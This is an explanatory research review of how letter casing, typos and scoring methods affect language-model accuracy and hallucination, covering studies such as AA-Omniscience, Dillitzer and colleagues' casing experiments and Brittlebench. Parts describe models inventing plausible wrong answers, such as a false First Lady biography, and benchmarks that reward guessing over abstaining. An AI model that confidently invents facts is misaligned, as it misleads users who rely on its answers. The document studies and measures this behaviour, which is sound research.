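This work also helps explain why an invented answer has the right form. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on detailed biographies wrote that Edith Wilson was First Lady from 1958 to 1962 and the wife of Lyndon Johnson. (She was married to Woodrow Wilson.) A model fine-tuned on shorter answers wrote only that she was a former First Lady. A model that has learned to answer questions about roles with a character's name can likewise produce a plausible name even when it retrieves nothing about the actress.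 The experiments used small, old models and none involved lowercased names, but the basic incentive should also apply to larger models.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it learned earlier. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on question sets with different proportions of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it eventually learned them, it made more errors on questions about facts it had learned before fine-tuning. Stopping the training early prevented much of this loss of accuracy.

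That result gives some support to users who blame confabulation on overfitting, since much of the damage came late in training, when the model was fitting examples it had initially failed to learn. But the study used one model and short factual questions, and it did not test whether the damaged model was more sensitive to spelling or casing.

### Tests that reward guesses

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on public tests. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of these tests encourage guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than an abstention.

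Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average gain from guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should abstain unless it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same criticism when it introduced its factual test, AA-Omniscience. It wrote that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question and gives laboratories a reason to train them to do so.

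The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from public tests. A test influences a model only through the decisions of its developers, who can also reward abstaining in training. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment shows that changing the reward for abstaining can be enough to change whether a model guesses. Benchmark overfitting could therefore make a model invent more answers without making it more sensitive to casing.

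### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, as 3,000 questions with open answers, which each model answers once without tools. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

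incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it does not measure how often the model makes false statements overall. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 15 has a rate of 15/30, or 50%. A model with 30 correct answers, 35 wrong ones and 35 abstentions also has a rate of 50%, although it makes more than twice as many false statements.

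| Model | Version of the test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Original | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Original | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | v1.1 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | v1.1 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | v1.1 | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and those for the two Gemini 4 models come from its results page for v1.1. When GPT-6.2 Astra lacks a correct answer, it gives a false one 59% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon does so only 4% of the time and otherwise abstains or gives a partial answer. That gap is very large for leading models released within months of each other.

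Guessing has also changed quickly within each company's models. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports the 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's earlier model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. A model can therefore guess less without answering fewer questions correctly. When Artificial Analysis introduced v1.1 in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower as a result, so the table does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

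A low rate of invented answers doesn't by itself mean that a model is knowledgeable. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis. The firm therefore also reports a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and treats abstentions as neutral. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable had the highest accuracy at 68%. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly, while Fable answered about 22% incorrectly.

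Different hallucination rates can measure quite different things. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. These figures could be compatible, because the rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are and on whether the calculation includes correct answers.

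If lowercasing a name makes recall fail, a model that guesses as often as GPT-6.2 Astra seems more likely to invent a character, while one like Gemini 4 Argon seems more likely to abstain. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare two casings of the same question. A model might reliably abstain on facts it never learned but still invent an answer when it recognises a lowercased name and fails to retrieve a fact it did learn.

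## How much does letter case alone change attention and accuracy?

Putting a whole prompt in lowercase barely changes chat models' scores on standard tests. The most detailed evidence comes from Dillitzer and colleagues, who changed only the casing of test questions and recorded the models' accuracy and attention. Some other casing patterns changed accuracy by 15 points or more, but those patterns marked the correct answer, which a user asking about an actress can't do in their question.

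### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested 13 models. Seven are ordinary chat models, two are text models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and four accept images as well as text. The nine text models have between 1 and 20 billion parameters, so none is among the strongest models now in use.

The text models were evaluated on three main tests. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. In SQuADv2, the model reads a passage and answers a question about it, and the exact-match score is the share of replies that match the reference answer word for word.

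Each question appeared in its normal casing and in 15 altered versions. Three versions put the entire text in capitals, lowercase or title case (a capital at the start of every word). For the other twelve, the researchers used the benchmark's answer key to find the correct answer and put it in capitals, title case, alternating case ("aNsWeR") or lowercase, while the surrounding text kept its original casing or had a different casing from the answer.

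They measured attention before the model wrote anything. When a transformer updates a token, it divides that token's attention among the tokens it can see, and each share is an attention weight. Dillitzer and colleagues took the weights from the final layer, averaged them over the layer's parallel attention units (called heads), discarded the system prompt and control tokens, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The "attention mass" of the answer is then

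attention mass = sum of the rescaled weights on the answer's tokens

A mass of 0.017 means that 1.7% of the model's attention went to the correct answer. Attention mass doesn't measure whether the model interpreted that answer correctly.

### Lowercasing the whole prompt

The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B produced these results, with attention mass measured on MMLU-Pro:

| Casing | MMLU-Pro (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | SQuADv2 exact match (%) | Attention mass |
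|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.59 | 72.65 | 29.66 | 0.017 |
| All lowercase | 29.43 | 73.50 | 29.66 | 0.017 |
| All capitals | 28.10 | 75.21 | 28.81 | 0.018 |
| All title case | 28.43 | 73.50 | 29.66 | 0.018 |
| Answer in capitals, rest lowercase | 44.39 | 83.76 | 29.66 | 0.022 |
| Answer in capitals, rest normal | 44.22 | 83.76 | 29.66 | 0.022 |
| Answer in alternating case, rest normal | 20.37 | 43.59 | 30.51 | 0.027 |
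| Answer in lowercase, rest normal | 29.93 | 72.65 | 29.66 | 0.017 |

The percentages fit test sets of 1,203, 117 and 118 questions. If those sizes are right, lowercasing everything reduced Llama's total number of correct answers by two on MMLU-Pro, raised it by one on ARC-Challenge and left it unchanged on SQuADv2.

The other six ordinary chat models changed by similarly small amounts when the researchers lowercased everything:

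| Chat model | MMLU-Pro (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | SQuADv2 exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.46 → 14.05 | 47.86 → 48.72 | 7.63 → 7.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.94 → 25.27 | 70.09 → 70.09 | 40.68 → 38.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.53 → 21.45 | 71.79 → 71.79 | 8.47 → 8.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.84 → 29.59 | 75.21 → 73.50 | 21.19 → 21.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.07 → 39.32 | 88.03 → 87.18 | 32.20 → 32.20 |
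| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.70 → 52.37 | 94.02 → 93.16 | 41.53 → 41.53 |

Lowercasing everything changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points in either table, which is only two questions on the smaller tests. On MMLU-Pro, which has about ten times as many questions, no model's score changed by more than 0.41 points. Adding capitals sometimes lowered accuracy more. Gemma 3 1B fell from 47.86% to 41.88% on ARC-Challenge when the whole text was in capitals, and Mistral 7B fell from 75.21% to 70.09% in title case. Lowercasing probably has less effect because most letters in ordinary English are already lowercase.

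The effect looks larger on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where Qwen2.5 7B solved 11.9% in normal casing and 17.0% in lowercase. I would not read much into this gain, because it amounts to about eight problems on a test where the model failed most problems, and its score also rose to 13.8% in capitals. The researchers also checked German, Spanish and Russian text. Lowercasing shifted Qwen's attention to the answer by less than 0.04 percentage points in each language, even in German, which capitalizes every noun.

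Many individual answers could have changed without much effect on these averages. Llama's net loss of two MMLU-Pro questions could mean that only two answers changed, both from right to wrong. It could also mean that 40 answers went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, so that about 6.5% of the answers flipped. In the programming experiment by Andersson and colleagues, individual results flipped in both directions while the total barely changed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures such flips separately from average accuracy, but Dillitzer and colleagues report only totals for their casing schemes.

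The tests also differ from the sitcom question because they supply the answer. SQuADv2 includes it in the passage, and the two multiple-choice tests list it among the options, so a model that can't produce a fact unaided may still recognise it. Few exam questions depend on identifying one person. Lowercasing a typical exam question removes the capital at the start of each sentence and perhaps a few others, most of which don't matter. In "Which role did Marin Hinkle play?", it changes the name that the answer depends on. The near-zero averages are therefore good evidence that models can read lowercase text, but weak evidence about how well they recall facts from a lowercased name.

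### Capitals that give away the answer

When Dillitzer and colleagues put only the correct answer in capitals, Llama's MMLU-Pro score rose from 29.59% to 44.39%, or about 178 more correct answers. Mistral 7B gained slightly more, from 29.84% to 45.14%, while Qwen2.5 7B gained only 2.6 points. The researchers conclude that models have learned to treat capitals as a sign of importance and that uppercase emphasis is "productive".

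The experimenters needed the answer key to decide what to capitalise, so these gains don't show robustness. In a multiple-choice question, the text they capitalised is presumably the correct option. A student who saw one option printed in capitals might choose it without knowing the subject, and a model could do the same. The researchers openly used the key to isolate the effect of casing, and they don't offer the method as a way to improve a model. But their design can't distinguish a model that reads the right option more carefully from one that picks the option that stands out. Capitalising a single wrong option would help, because a model that follows the capitals should then do worse, but none of the 15 schemes does this.

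Llama's ARC-Challenge score fell from 72.65% to 43.59% when the correct answer was in alternating case, even though the answer received more attention than under any other treatment in the table. The researchers' explanation is that each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so when an odd-looking word takes more of it, the surrounding text gets less and the model may lose track of the context. In Qwen2.5 7B, one head in layer 24 gave the answer 18.9 percentage points more attention than before. The model's internal vectors also moved further from their normal values than they did with a capitalised answer.

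A simpler explanation is that the model chose a clean option because the correct one looked garbled. The SQuADv2 results favour this explanation. SQuADv2 has no options to choose between, but it does require reading a passage, so a model that lost track of the context should do badly. Yet putting only the answer in alternating case changed the exact-match score by no more than two questions in any of the seven models. Capitalising the answer also made little difference. Most of the large effects, good and bad, came from multiple-choice tests in which the casing made one option look different from the others.

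The same reasoning may explain why lowercasing one phrase sometimes did more harm than lowercasing everything. When only the correct answer was in lowercase, MMLU-Pro scores fell by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5 14B, 2.5 for Mistral 7B, 1.7 for Gemma 2 2B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5 7B. When the whole text was in lowercase, none of these models lost more than 0.33 points, perhaps because all the options still looked alike. Lowercasing only the correct answer is the scheme that sounds most like lowercasing a name, but it changes one of the answer options, not the subject of the question.

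Odd casing often splits a word into more tokens, and a word's attention mass is the sum over its tokens, so the added tokens could account for some of the extra attention. The researchers checked this with short sentences in which changing the word's case did not add tokens. Alternating case still raised the word's attention mass by 2.35 percentage points, and capitals raised it by 0.54, so the number of tokens does not explain all of the increase.

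Another experiment gives some idea of what a name loses when it is lowercased. Dillitzer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to generate 500 neutral sentences, each with one chosen word, and asked Qwen2.5 7B which single word had received its "primary focus". It named the chosen word 12.6% of the time in normal casing, 59.6% when the word began with a capital, and 92.6% when it was entirely in capitals. A model's report about its own attention is doubtful evidence of what happens inside it. Also, in a neutral sentence, an unexpected capital is almost the only reason to pick one word over another. Still, a single capital can clearly mark a word as special. A question such as "which role did marin hinkle play?" has other clues to which words matter, including its grammar, so losing the capitals should matter less there.

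### Do reasoning models ignore casing?

Letter case appeared to have almost no effect on the two text models that reason before answering, Qwen3 4B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. In the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5 7B, putting the answer in alternating case raised the answer's attention mass by up to 2.77 percentage points on average. The largest rises for that treatment were 0.23 points in Qwen3 and 0.07 in gpt-oss. Accuracy mostly stayed within half a point of its normal level. Dillitzer and colleagues propose that reasoning acts as a "buffer", in which the model sets aside the surface form of the words and continues with their meaning.

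The idea is plausible, because a reasoning model may begin by restating the question with the usual capitals, which would put the familiar form of the name in its context before it answers. But the accuracy figures can't support the claim, because both models' scores were so low with normal casing that they had almost no room to fall. gpt-oss answered 0.33% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, or about four of 1,203, and one of 117 on ARC-Challenge. Qwen3 scored 3.74% and 6.84% respectively. Guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, and about 25% on ARC-Challenge, whose questions normally have four. The scoring program therefore probably missed most of the models' answers, perhaps because they were still reasoning when they reached a length limit.

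The attention figures are also weak evidence for a buffer. The researchers recorded attention before the first output token, when the models had not yet begun to reason. Both models also gave the answer very little attention to start with, so small absolute changes are expected. On ARC-Challenge, alternating case against a lowercase background raised the answer's attention mass from 0.006 to 0.010 in Qwen3 and from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen2.5 7B. Both rose by roughly two-thirds, although rounding makes the Qwen3 figure imprecise. Qwen3 may therefore have reacted about as strongly as the ordinary model, relative to its starting point.

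The results for the image models point in the opposite direction. The researchers changed the casing of a text description and left the picture unchanged. On average, odd casing shifted 1.85 percentage points of the models' total attention from the picture to the text, cutting the picture's normal share by about 12%. The relative drop was larger in the two reasoning models than in the two that answer directly. The largest drop, 43.7%, was in Qwen3-VL 2B Thinking, with the object's name in capitals and the other words in alternating case. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning protects a model from casing, and a fair test would need reasoning models that score normally on the benchmark.

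Scoring failures may affect other casing results too. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), one image model scored about 90% when the answer options were labeled with capital letters. With one style of lowercase label, its score appears to have ranged from 4% to 91%, depending on other details of the format. A score of 4% is far below what random guessing would get, so part of that range probably reflects how the scoring program read the answers.

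### The "capital letter test"

In mid-2023, articles such as BGR's *This test might be an easy way to distinguish humans from AI* (2023) spread the belief that stray capitals confuse chatbots. BGR's writer first asked ChatGPT "what is a Quantum computer?" and got much the same answer as without the unneeded capital. The writer then typed "whURAat iADAs a quDAYASantuKLm comRALRputer?", and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't understand.

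Only the first of these prompts tests casing. In the other, the writer inserted extra letters into every word, which the reader has to remove before the question makes sense. The Christian Science Monitor made a similar distinction when its own oddly capitalised question, about a name for a cat, got a sensible reply. The articles were probably based on an early version of *Bot or Human?*, in which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked for single questions that people answer easily and chatbots do not. A later version relies on tasks that require a model to manipulate individual characters, such as counting letters, applying substitution rules and recognising pictures made of typed characters. Failure at these tasks is weak evidence about casing, and the BGR writer expected the capital letter test to stop working as models improved.

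Casing can also affect whether a chat model refuses a request, which is a separate matter from whether it recalls a fact.

### Names without capitals

Missing capitals were a serious problem for older software that looked for names. *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (2019) describes unreliable capitals as typical of user-written text and not unusual even in formal documents. *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* (2019) is also devoted to the problem. Before chat models, a program that answered factual questions usually had to find the name in the question and match it to a database entry, a step called entity linking. Many of these programs used capitals to find the name, and if they missed it, they had nothing to look up.

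*No One is Perfect* (2018) reports that the score of an entity linker called DBpedia Spotlight dropped from 0.64 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect, when the name in the question was in lowercase. In an experiment described in *Distantly Supervised Question Parsing* (2019), researchers lowercased every question in a standard test set. The accuracy of one linker, EARL, fell by about 60 points to 0.6%, and that of another, Falcon, fell by 29 points to 45.3%. The researchers' own system, which relied less on capitals, lost 15 points.

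Commercial systems had the same weakness. In *Robustness Gym* (2021), Microsoft's linker scored 66.0% on sentences in which every name had a capital and 35.7% on sentences in which none did, and Google's scored 54.1% and 38.2%. The two groups contained different sentences, so something other than casing may explain part of the gap. Some other linkers in the comparison had stable scores, which suggests that the weakness came from how particular linkers worked.

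A chat model has no separate step for finding names that must succeed before the rest can run, so these failures don't carry over directly. Figures from different studies are also hard to compare. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering test prompts in a standard way, notes that researchers usually write their own code for such changes and that small differences in the code affect the results.

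A more recent paper, *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), found a smaller effect for names. It tested embedding models, which turn a text into a vector so that a search program can find similar texts. When it altered authors' names in several small ways, including their casing and punctuation, the name's influence on the vector typically changed by less than 12%. This suggests that a lowercased name still resembles the original to a language model, but the test did not require the models to recall anything about the author.

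Nishida and colleagues ran what is still the closest test of recall, asking questions without any text that contained the answer. Wikipedia classes 953 of the alternative names in their dataset as other capitalisations, about a fifth of the spelling variants, and 1,005 as miscapitalisations, about a third of the common errors. The three chat models in the study, including GPT-4o-mini, also changed some answers when only the name changed.

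Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B whether two forms of a name referred to the same thing. For spelling variants, it did little better than chance and answered yes for only about 30% of the true pairs. Yet its answers to factual questions were more consistent across spelling variants than across other kinds of variants. A model can therefore recall the same fact from two spellings without being able to confirm that they refer to the same thing, so asking it whether "marin hinkle" is Marin Hinkle would be a poor way to predict its answer about her role.

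The dataset is public, so anyone could calculate how often answers flip in the two capitalisation groups alone. That rate would only approximate the rate for lowercased names of people, because many of the alternative titles probably differ by just one or two capitals, and some name organisations or works rather than people.

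## How brittle are current models to other small changes, and how is this measured?

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so some researchers count the flips themselves. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as written and then answers them again with typos added. If ten answers turn from right to wrong and eight turn from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points. The flip rate, which is the share of questions whose correctness changes after a surface change, is 18%. Both measures come from the same two numbers:

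change in accuracy = share turned right − share turned wrong

flip rate = share turned right + share turned wrong

When a user lowercases a name and gets a wrong answer, the change may have flipped the answer from right to wrong. The flip rate, or the share of answers that change after such an edit, would show how unusual this is, but most published tests report only the change in accuracy.

Models with similar flip rates can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers after one type of change to the prompt, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. Mistral 7B's flip rate ranged from 15% to 38% depending on the task. These rates count every changed answer, including one wrong answer replaced by another,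 so they are higher than rates that count only changes between right and wrong.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A flip rate compares two versions of a question. To compare many versions at once, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers question D correctly in wording P, and 0 if it does not. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

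E_P[Y | D] is the share of wordings for which the model gets question D right. The first term measures how much this share differs between questions, so it is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second term is the average variance within a question, which is zero if the wording never affects whether the answer is correct. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total variance.

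Here is the calculation for four questions in two wordings:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Four of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within questions averages 0.125, and the shares in the fourth column also have a variance of 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for half of the total, and the brittleness score is 0.5. Accuracy is 50% with both wordings, so comparing the averages would show no effect from wording.

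The score also depends on the model's accuracy. With two wordings, the second term is always a quarter of the flip rate, but the total variance shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. If the model with the 18% flip rate fell from 70% to 68% accuracy, its brittleness score would be about 0.21. If it fell from 92% to 90%, the score would be about 0.55, even though the same number of answers flipped. Comparing a strong model's score with a weak model's can therefore be misleading.

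Romanou and colleagues point out other limits. They ran each version of a question once, so any random variation in a model's output counts as sensitivity to wording. A harsher set of changes would raise every model's score. The score also excludes cases in which a model changes from one wrong answer to another, such as from one invented character to a different one.

### What Brittlebench found

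Brittlebench, the test that Romanou and colleagues built around this method, rewrites the questions of existing tests in 15 ways. The version of October 2026 sorts them into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
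- Added text gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or explains the question in other words.
- Paraphrases reword the question in one of three ways, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

None of Brittlebench's 15 perturbations alters only the casing, so it offers no direct evidence about lowercased names. Its typos are also much more severe than a missing capital. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being selected, and so does each character in a selected word.

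With so many typos, a question could lose its meaning. The program that added them left equations alone, and the researchers checked the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge 2,400 altered questions, and it flagged only five as missing information needed for the original answer. One type of failure came from splitting phrases such as "greater than". Three human experts judged a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

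The main results cover eight models on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives losses in percentage points.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
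| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.0 |

Each figure in the table is the loss from the most damaging change in its group, so it is larger than the loss from a typical change. Among the word-level changes, typos were the most damaging for GPT-5, while runs of extra spaces were the most damaging for Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Claude lost 4.28 points from typos but only 0.19 from spaces around punctuation. The average loss across all six word-level changes was about 3.2 points for Claude, 5.5 for GPT-5 and 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

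These results don't establish that GPT-5 is more brittle than Claude. Resampling the six tests gave a 95% interval for the word-level loss of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which isn't its best-performing setting.

Word-level changes lowered the scores of larger open models slightly less than those of smaller models from the same developer, but larger models were not reliably more robust. *LANTERN* (2026), another test of altered prompts, found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness. Phi-4 had the largest drop (9.79%) on MuSR, a reasoning test, while Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro with typos than without.

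Surface changes can also alter which model appears to be best. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models, but not Claude or GPT-5, on each test before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though this may mean only that two models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

By the variance method, wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA it accounted for more than half. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning the models have reached similar levels of knowledge and now differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and weaker models may be guessing on many of its questions. A guess has such a small margin that almost any change can flip it.

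### Lighter typos and later models

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the newest model in the later tests, with its reasoning turned off and on. The paper put a typo in 10% of the words, either by replacing one character with a neighboring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with replaced characters and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with replaced characters and to 81.8% with swapped letters.

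Typos therefore still affect newer models, but the evidence that reasoning makes them more sensitive is weaker. Each test had only 100 questions, so the difference between the two modes with wrong-key typos was about 22 answers out of 400. Romanou and colleagues found the opposite for Claude, whose score fell slightly less when it reasoned step by step.

Some of the accuracy loss in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came from changes in meaning. One of the four tests, GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems, and the typos could fall on numbers. Swapping two digits turns 48 into 84, which changes the correct answer, so it isn't a surface change. In 237 cases where one of four open models had solved the original problem, the answer became wrong 77% of the time when the swapped characters hit a number and 33% of the time when they did not. But 33% is still a high rate, and accuracy also fell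 on tests that depend much less on numbers.

In other studies, typos lowered scores by anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 15. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typos to only 5% of the words in MMLU questions. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses in French. It tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on seven kinds of task, with missing apostrophes, missing accents and keyboard typos.

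| Study | Share of words with typos | Models | Loss in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | about 50% | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models | 4.3 to 9.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues, wrong keys | 10% | GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and four open models | 8.0 to 14.7 |
| Yu and colleagues, wrong keys | 10% | six open models | 0.9 to 4.0 |
| *At the Edge of Understanding* | 5% | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini | 7.3 to 15.7 |

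Studies with more typos don't report larger losses, so the number of typos is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences. The studies also differ in their models, tests and languages, and in how carefully the researchers preserved meaning. Yu and colleagues changed only words of at least four letters, left first letters and all numbers alone, and avoided typos that produced another common word. Two AI models then screened every question, and professional reviewers checked a sample. The small losses they found are probably the best guide to the effect of harmless misspellings, at least for models like the ones they tested.

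The result for GPT-4o mini is particularly hard to attribute to typos alone. The model lost about 7 points when 5% of the words had typos, but only another 6 when the share rose to 75%. Something else may have differed between the original and altered tests, such as the prompt format.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a small margin, meaning a small gap in probability between the two most likely options, makes an answer more likely to flip. They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly in the original French into four equal groups by margin. In all six models, answers turned wrong most often in the group with the smallest margins. Flips were much rarer in the groups with large margins. Combining the three kinds of change at the higher intensity lowered total accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points.

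This directly supports the margin explanation of flips. In one example, Qwen3 14B was asked to divide 30,000 by 10 twice. It correctly chose 300 when a few accents were missing, but chose a wrong option when one more was missing. The same pattern should hold for a lowercased name, although Yu and colleagues did not change casing and used multiple-choice questions.

The effect also depends on which words change. Zhu and colleagues added typos to arithmetic problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the typos were in that sentence and by 21.0 points when they were in an equally long part that the solution needed. Tests that scatter changes across a long prompt may therefore understate the effect of changing the name in a short question, even though a missing capital is milder than a typo.

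The same researchers found that typos tend to split words into more tokens, and that answers flipped more often when words were split more. But splitting alone did little harm in a smaller experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers imitated the errors of software that reads scanned text, such as confusing similar-looking characters. These errors split words more than ordinary typos did, but with errors in 20% of the words, accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems fell only from 95% to 93%. Swapping letters in 10% of the words lowered it to 79%. The researchers suggest that the scanning errors did less harm because the model had seen the resulting fragments before. Another possible reason is that the swaps changed more of the numbers.

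### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Concern about small changes to prompts predates these models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues, in work first posted in 2023 and cited by Romanou and colleagues, showed that changing a prompt's casing, spacing and separators could significantly change a model's score. They changed only the format around a question, such as its labels. Later studies found that rewording the instructions or reordering the answer options could also change scores and rankings.

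Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Many scoring programs give full credit to only one form of reply. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that compares words gives it only half credit. On multiple-choice tests, some programs compare the probabilities the model gives to the option labels instead of scoring a written reply. A prompt that asks for a full sentence can lower the probability of a bare "B" even if the model would choose B in that sentence.

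One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and compared rigid scoring with grading by another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two methods differed most for Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini graded the answers, the standard deviation was about half a point. Gemini's grading also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

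Two further results support their case. On MATH, a test of mathematics problems, the rule-based program could recognise equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. Two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and an early Mistral 7B, also had much more stable results when the judge scored them, so improvements in recent models can't be the whole explanation.

The objection applies to part of Brittlebench. Its scoring program accepts only an option letter inside a special answer tag, so a model that chooses correctly but omits the tag gets no credit. Random guessing would score roughly 20% to 25%, and several scores are too low for misunderstanding to explain. When the prompt included a few solved examples, padding with quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B from 33.1% to 10.7%. The model had also scored higher without the examples, at 43.5%, so the program may have been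 missing answers even before the researchers added padding.

This casts most doubt on the padding results, including the largest loss in the table, 21.61 points. It also weakens the 63% figure for changed rankings, because padding with quotation marks and line breaks disrupted the rankings most. Splitting words and adding spaces around punctuation disrupted them much less.

The word-level losses are harder to dismiss, though scoring may inflate them too. In a separate analysis of Claude, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which the program could not extract an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%, under typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points. Failed extraction may account for some of this difference, but the separate analysis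 also appears to pool all the questions, which gives more weight to large tests such as MMLU.

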